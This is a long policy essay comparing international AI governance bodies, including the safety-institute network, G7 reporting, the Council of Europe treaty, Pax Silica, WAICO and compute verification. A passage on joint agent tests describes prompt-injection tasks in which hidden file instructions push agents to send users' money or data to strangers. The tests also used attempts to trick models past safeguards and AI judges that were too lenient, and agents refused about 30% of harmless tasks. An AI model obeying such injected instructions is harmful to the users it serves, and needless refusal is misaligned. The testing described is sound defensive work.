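The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). The other founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) builds on the statement of intent from the Seoul summit, and Kenya is the only member that had not backed that earlier statement.

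China was not a founder of the international network and has not joined since. In 2024 it wasn't obvious which Chinese body would have represented the country. Araujo and colleagues found that the Chinese AI Safety Network had little government involvement and no Chinese-language website, so it may have existed mainly for foreign readers. Chinese institutions presented a more plausible counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The international network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

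In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and says that public trust is vital to AI adoption. The new name fairly describes what the institutes had been doing together, but it would probably discourage a government that wanted the network to set limits on dangerous models.

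### Three joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published records of the joint tests to establish what each member did.

| Date | Models | Subject | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard tests, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore; the United Kingdom for hacking |
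| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | AI agents, partly in nine languages | Singapore; the United Kingdom, the EU and Australia for hacking |

The first exercise was a trial of methods, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did not expect it to produce new safety findings. In the second, more ambitious exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether a model that refused a harmful request in English would also refuse it in languages such as Farsi or Kiswahili (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, then people who knew each language checked them.

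Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In several languages, a model sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A quick check for warnings would miss those instructions.

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents on 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving somebody else's chat history. In others the user asked for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) that the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57%.

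These figures include failures that did no harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work out how to do it, which happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. Weak abilities could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team thought that the agents resisted some hidden instructions in Farsi only because they were bad at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator who set a minimum pass rate might therefore approve an incompetent agent that would become dangerous after an update.

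### Where the testers disagreed

In the third exercise, the AI judges' ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI ratings were usually more lenient. One judge identified that an agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". People can correct such errors, but checking every result by hand is slow, and developers often release new models.

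The human reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's identity, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Kristina Fort expects allied institutes to agree on tests fairly easily because their governments have similar values. Their values may have been similar enough here, but the reviewers still needed detailed rules for particular cases, as they would in a group of any size.

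A simpler problem was that one task in the hacking tests gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. They also contradict themselves about the effect of "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. In their analysis, a higher temperature hurt model E and made little difference to model F, but in their closing advice it is the other way round. Because the models are anonymous, outsiders can't easily repeat the test to find out which is right. These faults are unsurprising in a trial, but they would be serious if a government had used the results to block a model.

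The larger limitation is that anyone could already download the models named in the first two exercises, so the results could not have influenced the decision to release them.

Control over the tests was also uneven. Singapore and Britain had leading roles in all three exercises. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice errors in tools they did not control. Kenya's position resembles that of developing countries that complain about rules written elsewhere, except that Kenya belonged to the group. Canada, a rich country, had a similar role, and the records do not show whether either country wanted a larger one.

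Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise in the network's publications up to October 2026.

### Advice on how to test

The institutes have since concentrated on written guidance. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points they had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for, report how uncertain their results are, and explain the main findings in language that policymakers can understand. Few scientists would dispute these points. The institutes left open whether a test should start from an account of how the ability being tested could cause harm, and how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities. Any body that regulated frontier AI would have to answer both questions.

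The first full guidance came out in Seoul in July 2026, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is practical advice for independent evaluators on choosing an existing test, getting the best performance out of a model and finding mistakes in the test itself. The members did not cover:

- tests of agents
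- deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a harmful way
- studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is how one would measure help with a biological weapon
- how to interpret the results

A government worried about frontier AI would most want help with these subjects. The members reasonably chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and they plan to look at agents next. Still, ten like-minded members took 20 months to produce their first guidance, even though it was partly based on a draft the American institute had already written. The UN's much larger scientific panel published its first report within five months of its appointment. Summarizing research is easier than agreeing on how to do it, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that a small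 membership is enough to make a body fast.

### The G7's questions for companies

The G7's Hiroshima process is a better example of speed. The seven governments began it in May 2023 and agreed on principles and a code of conduct for developers by the end of October, before the Bletchley summit opened. Checking whether companies followed the code took longer. The OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April, including ones from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

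In the reports, companies describe how they look for risks, protect their models from theft, deal with incidents and label AI-generated content. Participation is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers against what the companies do. A reader can learn that a company has a procedure for testing models, but not necessarily what the tests found. In July 2026, participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize still complained that outsiders could see little of how the leading laboratories manage risks internally, beyond what the laboratories choose to publish.

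The framework was updated in May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. It now draws on more data sources, and its supporters are encouraging companies to describe incidents using the OECD's existing categories. This could be useful because governments can't compare incidents that each company defines in its own way.

A month later, the G7's leaders met at Évian in France. They had lunch with the heads of several AI companies, discussed sharing information about incidents, and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of their texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The leaders may still have been interested in it, since they often leave technical work to officials. But a voluntary scheme depends on companies believing that governments care about it, and the leaders missed an easy opportunity to show that they did.

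### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the allied bodies' agreements that would create binding law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it was not yet in force at the end of 2025.

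Even if all the countries its supporters hope for ratified the convention, it would do little about the most dangerous systems. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defense at all. It also mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and experiment with it internally, largely outside the treaty. Each government also decides whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks they pose by other means.

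The negotiators were mainly concerned with human rights, so it would be unfair to judge the treaty only by what it does about frontier AI. Its approach to private companies matters more for the argument about small groups, because the drafters were mostly democracies and still had to let governments differ in how they treat the companies that build nearly all advanced AI.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica comes closest to the coalition Dario Amodei wants, because its members have much of the chip supply chain. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the European Union, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

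Tanner and colleagues mention no safety standard that a country must meet to join. The summit's joint statement on AI, which the United States signed with 34 other countries, was about growth. The State Department's first project is a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a trial at Panama's ports. Pax Silica has the chips that an allied coalition could offer in return for safety commitments, but it does not ask for any. That may help explain why it grew so quickly.

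Several people in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize wondered what Pax Silica offers its members, since it has no public framework or roadmap. Many signatories apparently want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. This is an awkward start for a US-led coalition that is supposed to attract outsiders by offering access.

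### What changed when US policy changed

The United States created the institute network under President Biden, but its involvement fell sharply within months of his leaving office. It led the first joint test. In the second, its recorded contribution was helping to analyze the hacking results. It took no part in the third, although the other members used American software for one set of hacking tasks. In June 2025, shortly before the third test's results came out, the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to help industry write voluntary standards.

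CAISI has stayed in the network. It hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025 where members worked on their points of consensus, and many of those points reflect its work, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent standards agency, says CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence." A Chinese institute seems very unlikely to join on those terms. The statement also gives Beijing an excuse to dismiss the network's technical advice, most of which has nothing to do with political values.

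At home, CAISI's access to companies has grown. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to the agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024. But its place in American policy is less secure than these agreements suggest. In June, Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead that work, and NIST is only consulted. If the most sensitive information goes to the security agencies, CAISI may have little to share with its foreign partners.

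The change in US policy has probably damaged the Council of Europe's convention too. Biden's government signed it, but the current administration opposes global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify it. The treaty can take effect without the United States, but it would then not bind the country that produces most frontier models.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has ties to both Western governments and the United Nations. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley summit and has provided its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN's panel, leads the writing. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025. The report's advisory panel had nominees from some 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

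China had a real part in it, although British politicians had argued over inviting China to the summit where the project began. China's nominee on the panel for the first edition was Zeng Yi, who later led the World Internet Conference's plan for a UN platform, and the senior advisers included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. China also backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States, which had backed the first, did not.

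The report has also influenced rules in both countries. According to participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe, its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects now appears in Chinese AI law, and California drew on the report for its incident-reporting rules. This is second-hand evidence, but no other product of the allied bodies seems to have influenced Chinese law on AI risk.

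### Small membership, money and access

About 30 governments nominated experts to the International AI Safety Report, three times the membership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Yoshua Bengio's team still published an interim version in May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit. Britain paid for staff, and the experts did not need every government to approve their conclusions. A universal body with the same budget and freedom could probably have worked about as fast.

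Funding does not fully explain the institutes' roles in the joint tests, though. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for the British institute up to 2030 and C$50 million for the Canadian one, while the American institute had only $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff. Yet the American institute led a joint test, and the Canadian institute has no recorded model runs in any joint test. Araujo and colleagues' figures date from 2024, and plans may have changed, but an institute's experience and the role its partners give it also seem to matter.

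Access to companies may matter most. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's o1 before its release. These tests went deeper than anything the ten members have published together, because the institutes could examine an unreleased model. They are also the best evidence here for a small group, since a company that trusts two institutes with such a model might not trust ten, and would be even less likely to trust 193.

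But the companies' willingness had other causes too. Both developers are American, and Britain had spent heavily on hiring people who could run the tests. Neither institute had the legal power to demand a model, so a developer could have ended the arrangement by declining to share the next one. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers over general-purpose models, but they come from a law that 27 countries negotiated, not from membership in a smaller group of allies. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) notes that the office ran hacking tests itself.

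## Whether China's new AI organization is open to all in practice

In July 2026, China's government founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) outside the UN system, although it calls the United Nations the main channel of AI governance. Chinese officials say every country is welcome to join WAICO. By November, 38 countries had signed the founding agreement, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

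But Xue Lan also wants every country to have an equal part in making the rules, and a country could join WAICO and still have little influence over what the organization does.

### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 but gave little detail about how it would work. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at a summit in South Korea that November, and Vladimir Putin endorsed it in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. In June, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) relayed an invitation to all parties.

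No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The legal news site Zakon.kz reports that Kazakhstan's government put the agreement online for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing. That left almost no time to change the text. Governments may have negotiated in private, but it is unclear which of them, apart from China, had a real part in writing the agreement.

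Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their embassies in China. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight.

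The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision published by Xinhua. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Governments that missed the July ceremony could therefore still become founders, which counts slightly in favor of WAICO's openness.

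Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, the broadcaster Vesti reports. It is less clear whether the agreement has taken effect. The Russian business site Klerk says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the date probably applies only to the decree. A treaty with 38 signatories would usually need more than a couple of ratifications to take effect, and on 9 November Guo was still talking about setting up the organization.

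### What the members have agreed to

The full text of the agreement is hard to find. Klerk reports that Russia's foreign ministry has published it, but the Chinese legislature's decision gives only the title. The summaries from Xinhua and the Russian and Kazakh authorities mostly describe WAICO's aims and don't explain how a new country applies, how members vote, who pays, or how many ratifications the agreement needs.

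WAICO's voting rules could matter more than anything in the summaries. China also proposed and hosts the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which has more than 100 members. China has about 26% of the bank's votes, and the biggest decisions need 75%, so China can block them by itself. If WAICO's members vote in proportion to what they pay, China could have at least as much control. If each member has one vote, the other 37 could outvote China, though they might hesitate if it provided most of the funding.

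The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This is weak evidence of how WAICO will treat the United Nations, since NATO's members also affirm their faith in the Charter's purposes and NATO is not a UN body.

WAICO's members want AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair". The Russian government's summary, carried by Interfax, includes wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and ethical systems. It lists three main functions: making technical standards more consistent, helping different systems work together, and encouraging open-source development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the same three. Zakon.kz adds common approaches to the safe development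 of AI, but only for civilian purposes. WAICO's work therefore excludes military AI, as does the work of the UN's panel and Dialogue.

None of the three functions is to test frontier models, set limits on them or collect reports of accidents. The gap is striking because Xue told People's Daily in July, in an interview that Pekingnology translated, that loss of control was the most worrying kind of AI risk. WAICO could still address that risk as part of its work on safe development. Its support for open-source AI might make this harder, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and an organization that promotes open models would find it awkward to advise a developer to withhold one.

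Many members probably joined for other reasons. Guo said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The journalist who interviewed Xue recalled an Ethiopian representative saying that Chinese AI was particularly useful because it could handle Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users. A government that wants AI in its own language has a good reason to join, even if it disagrees with Chinese foreign policy.

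### Who has signed and who has not

Guo gave the number of members but did not name them. For the first 29 signatories, the table uses a list from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, carried by the Russian outlet 360. It then adds the eight later signatories. The RIA Novosti list matches Reuters' count of 10 African and 12 Asian signatories.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
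|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

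This makes 37 countries. The 38th is unclear, and so is which of the two Congos signed.

The list includes no G7 country and no member of the European Union. The large developing countries missing from it include India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico, Egypt and the Philippines. One of the missing countries could in principle be the 38th signatory, but India or a G7 country would probably have made headlines by signing.

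India's absence is the most telling. Of the ten countries that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in 2025, only India has not signed. It has its own ambitions to speak for the Global South and hosted the AI summit in February, so it may not want to join an organization that its main rival founded.

WAICO's members include one-party states (China, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam), absolute monarchies (Brunei and Oman) and democracies (Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal). In more than half of the 37 member countries, voters have little chance of removing the government. This would be a serious problem if WAICO wrote rules on surveillance or speech, but it matters much less if WAICO mainly trains engineers.

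China has previously attracted a much wider group of founders than WAICO's, including Western governments. Britain, France, Germany and Italy helped found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank despite American objections, and India was also a founder. But relations with China have worsened since then, and WAICO may have less to offer a rich country than a development bank did.

There is no sign that China turned anyone away. In that sense WAICO is more open than the ten-member network of safety institutes, and it already has more members than Pax Silica has signatories. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network, so its government presumably does not see membership as choosing a side. Seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, have also signed the WAICO treaty. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) quotes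 an Asian diplomat who told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in the region through capacity-building.

But support for China at the United Nations has not fully carried over to WAICO. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building, nearly four times as many as have signed the WAICO agreement. Co-sponsoring a resolution commits a government to almost nothing, so it was a poor guide to how many would join a Chinese-led organization. Some governments may be waiting to see WAICO's budget.

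China describes WAICO's founders in less universal terms than it uses in its invitation. On the evening of the signing, Wang told Pakistan's foreign minister that China had set up WAICO with "like-minded countries" (志同道合国家), according to Wu (2026), in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* ("China Founds World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 Countries"). British officials used nearly the same words before the Bletchley summit. The phrase may only have been a courtesy to a guest, but WAICO did begin as new AI forums usually do, with a sympathetic group that hopes others will follow.

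### Xue's defense and Basu's suspicion

Xue says the idea that WAICO might replace the United Nations in some areas is "a complete misconception". He thinks the United Nations provides legitimacy and WAICO would turn ideas into action. There is some evidence for this view, since neither the UN's Dialogue nor its scientific panel supplies computers or training. He also thinks China has the companies, researchers and political will to do the practical work.

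An *Economic Daily* commentary, which Sina reposted on 15 November, makes a similar case. It describes AI governance as badly fragmented, with far too little representation for developing countries, and presents China's quick ratification as a response. WAICO may well help with representation. Xue himself complained in April about a "maze of rules", and it is harder to see how another organization would reduce that fragmentation, especially one that works on technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union and ISO already do.

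China's rivals could also use Xue's defense. If the United Nations can provide legitimacy while a smaller body acts, the allied safety institutes could claim to complement the UN too. Xue could answer that WAICO invites every country and the institutes do not, but that difference only concerns who may join. Both arrangements let a smaller group do the work before most countries have agreed to it.

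Basu, who does not speak for the Carnegie Endowment, expects China to use WAICO to align its members' positions before they negotiate at the United Nations. He also expects WAICO to extend China's network of AI cooperation centers, which includes one for the BRICS countries in Shanghai and one with Laos. He acknowledged before the signing that WAICO's functions were unclear, so his predictions rest on China's earlier diplomacy, not on anything WAICO has done.

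Russia's foreign ministry wants WAICO to treat the United Nations as the central platform for discussing AI and to assist the negotiations there, according to a report on Rambler from TASS, another Russian state agency. This fits both Xue's account of WAICO as support for the UN and Basu's account of it as coordination. The two could both be right, because an organization can train engineers in Zambia and also circulate draft resolutions before a vote.

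Members of the European Union and the African Group regularly agree on positions before UN meetings, so coordination isn't a problem in itself. It would become one if countries had to support China's position to keep receiving help, or if members settled a text in Shanghai and left everyone else to accept or reject it at the UN.

WAICO's 38 signatories could not carry a United Nations vote on their own. A simple majority of all 193 members is 97, so they would need 59 more votes even if they all agreed. They could have more influence over drafting. The developing countries' negotiating bloc has more than 130 members, and a few dozen governments that arrived with an agreed text might persuade many of the others to start from it.

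António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the AI initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

He welcomed WAICO warmly but did not give it any of the UN's work, at least in the remarks that Xinhua chose to report. His principle is also demanding for an organization that then had 29 members. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, hoped for more, saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of global AI. It would be difficult for WAICO to do that while remaining only a complement to the United Nations.

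### What WAICO could do to support either account

If WAICO's members arrive at the UN Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027 with a common text, that will be early evidence for Basu's prediction. Their votes in later years would be stronger evidence, except for countries such as Belarus and Cuba, which often side with China already. Basu's prediction would gain more support if Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya moved closer to China on sovereignty or censorship than similar countries outside WAICO did. If they kept disagreeing with China and still received as much help as before, that would support Xue.

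WAICO could also publish its voting rules, its budget and a list of the projects it pays for. Outsiders could then check whether aid goes to the countries that need it most or to those that agree with Beijing, and whether members may spend it on systems from outside China. A program that paid only for Chinese models and equipment would be closer to export promotion than to a public good.

How WAICO sets technical standards will be another sign of whether it is open in practice. It could submit its drafts to the ITU or ISO, where countries outside WAICO can amend them, which would fit Xue's description of a body that complements existing institutions. If its members instead required suppliers to meet standards written only within WAICO, they would be creating the kind of separate system that Chinese officials accuse the United States of building.

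The hardest test of WAICO's openness is whether members would have a say over China's own models. Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the most advanced models. If so, a WAICO rule on frontier AI would mostly restrict Chinese companies. Dozens of governments without frontier developers would then want a say over those companies, much as they do over American companies at the United Nations. Kenya or Brazil could, for example, ask WAICO to test Chinese models in Kiswahili or Portuguese and publish the results. If Beijing agreed, and allowed even poor results to be published, members would have some influence over the systems they use. If it refused, they would still have access to Chinese AI but would have to rely on Chinese developers and officials to tell them whether it was safe.

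## Which safety tasks need every state and which need only a few

The United Nations has assessed the evidence on AI, a network of ten members has tested models, and WAICO plans to help poorer countries obtain the technology. Nobody planned this division of work, but a similar one may make sense because different tasks need different members.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess evidence. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make models safer. Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, co-wrote the paper with several people who worked for Google DeepMind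 or OpenAI, whose models such bodies would oversee.

The table divides the work into six tasks. One of them, reporting incidents, is missing from Ho and colleagues' list of functions.

| Task | Who has to take part | What must stay secret | If membership is too wide | If membership is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Scientists from rival countries | Instructions for causing harm | Governments bargain over the wording | Outsiders dismiss the findings |
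| Testing models | Developers, and testers they trust | Unreleased models and their dangerous abilities | Companies withhold their best models | Testers miss failures in other languages |
| Writing standards | Countries whose developers must follow them | Technical advances that a standard could reveal | Talks fall behind the technology | Other countries may refuse to join later |
| Reporting incidents | Any country where a system escapes or does damage | Security flaws that nobody has fixed | Attackers learn about the flaws | Victims get no warning |
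| Verifying limits on development | Countries with large data centers or advanced chip factories | Models, data and code | Rivals use inspections to steal secrets | Developers move to places without inspectors |
| Sharing benefits | Suppliers, donors and the countries that need help | Models too dangerous to distribute | Dangerous technology spreads | Recipients have no say in what they get |

### Evidence, tests and standards

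A universal body can assess evidence fairly easily because its findings don't oblige anyone to act. But Ho and colleagues warn that broad representation may make it harder for experts to agree, especially when there is little research to settle their disputes. They compare AI with climate science, where one recent assessment drew on 14,000 papers. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the UN panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. This makes the findings difficult to dismiss, but the panel could overlook a danger that only a few specialists have noticed. It could avoid this by also documenting scientific disagreements, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes as part of its mandate.

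For testing, the developer's cooperation matters most. Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders with access to an advanced model might copy it or learn how to build a similar one. The risk depends on the test. Testers can look for dangerous behavior by sending requests to a model that stays on the company's computers, but they need the model itself to study its internal workings. An older model may be enough for that research. Many countries could therefore help design tests, particularly in their own languages, while a few institutes run them on unreleased models.

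Setting standards can also reveal secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests requiring developers to get a license for any model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Suppose an American company discovers a training method ten times as efficient. It could then train an equally capable model with 10²³ operations, so the threshold should fall. But if the US government explained why, every other member would learn that the method existed.

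It could recommend the lower number without giving a reason, much as governments give intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without revealing their sources. The other members would have to take the recommendation on trust, which allies are more likely to do. Trager and colleagues therefore think global standards could exist alongside stricter ones among allies. Ho and colleagues would also let small groups deal with urgent risks first, though they acknowledge this may make other countries harder to recruit.

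### Incidents and benefits

A warning system becomes more useful with each new member, because an AI agent can break into a computer almost anywhere. The planned US–China channel would connect only two governments. Connecting every pair of the 193 UN members would take 18,528 separate channels, while connecting each member to a central office would take 193.

The office could tell every government that an agent was attacking hospitals, but give details of the security flaw only to the software's maker and the countries under attack. Even a government that nobody trusted with those details could then protect its hospitals.

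Sharing benefits also needs wide membership, but it depends less on frontier developers than one might expect. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) describes a brief that the UN panel published the day before the Barbados summit. The panel says countries can build narrow systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models to local needs, and that they can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. This helps poorer countries, but it also makes access to frontier models a weaker incentive.

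Access may not be enough. Ho and colleagues think the main obstacles are often education, infrastructure and the lack of local businesses that can use the technology. The panel found that data had the highest value for reuse but attracted the least investment. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) argues that the UN's own plans would strengthen the companies whose power worries its panel. A fund that let recipients choose projects might reduce that risk, since they could pay for local data and training instead of subscriptions to foreign services.

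### How inspectors could verify a limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two problems. Inspectors have to check that the computing work a developer reports follows the rules, and that nobody is doing large-scale work in secret. Suppose developers must test every frontier model for its ability to help with biological weapons. An inspector would need to know that the developer had tested the same model it later released, and that it had not secretly trained another one elsewhere.

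Baker and colleagues suggest six sources of evidence. Three depend on equipment: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

With sensors, a check might begin with the developer reporting what its chips have been doing. Inspectors then estimate from the power records how much computing took place, and if the report accounts for only two-thirds of it, they ask about the rest. A small group of chips that both sides have secured repeats parts of the reported work. If the results don't match, the report was probably false. The comparison could be automatic, so the inspectors would not have to see the model.

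Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could evade the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center and the outside world, which would avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. Somebody would still have to work out from the recordings whether the developer had broken a rule.

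*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Governments could begin periodic inspections now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although inspections are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. They would also let foreigners into the inspected facilities. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets, so an American or Chinese laboratory would have good reason to worry about espionage.

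New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, while two South Korean companies and one American company produce the specialized memory. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. A US–China agreement would therefore need help from at least Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations.

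Enforcing export controls could provide some practice for verifying a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it answers a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometers from the server. This would show roughly where the chip was, but not what it was doing. China would probably distrust a system that the United States had built to enforce its export controls, so a trial that monitored chips in both countries would be better preparation.

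### Whether only two countries matter

The best argument for concentrating on the United States and China is still their share of computing power. In 2025, the United States had 75% and China had 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the UN panel's report, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. These figures exclude smaller clusters and any that remain undiscovered.

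Computing power is also an imperfect guide to who can build advanced AI. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. China produced more than half as many notable models as the United States, although it had only about a fifth as much computing power in the largest clusters.

The two countries' dominance will matter less if developers can build dangerous models in smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's size by the equivalent number of H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. One program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10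 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

Whether small facilities matter depends on where governments set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows the estimated time a facility would take to reach each limit, assuming one H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

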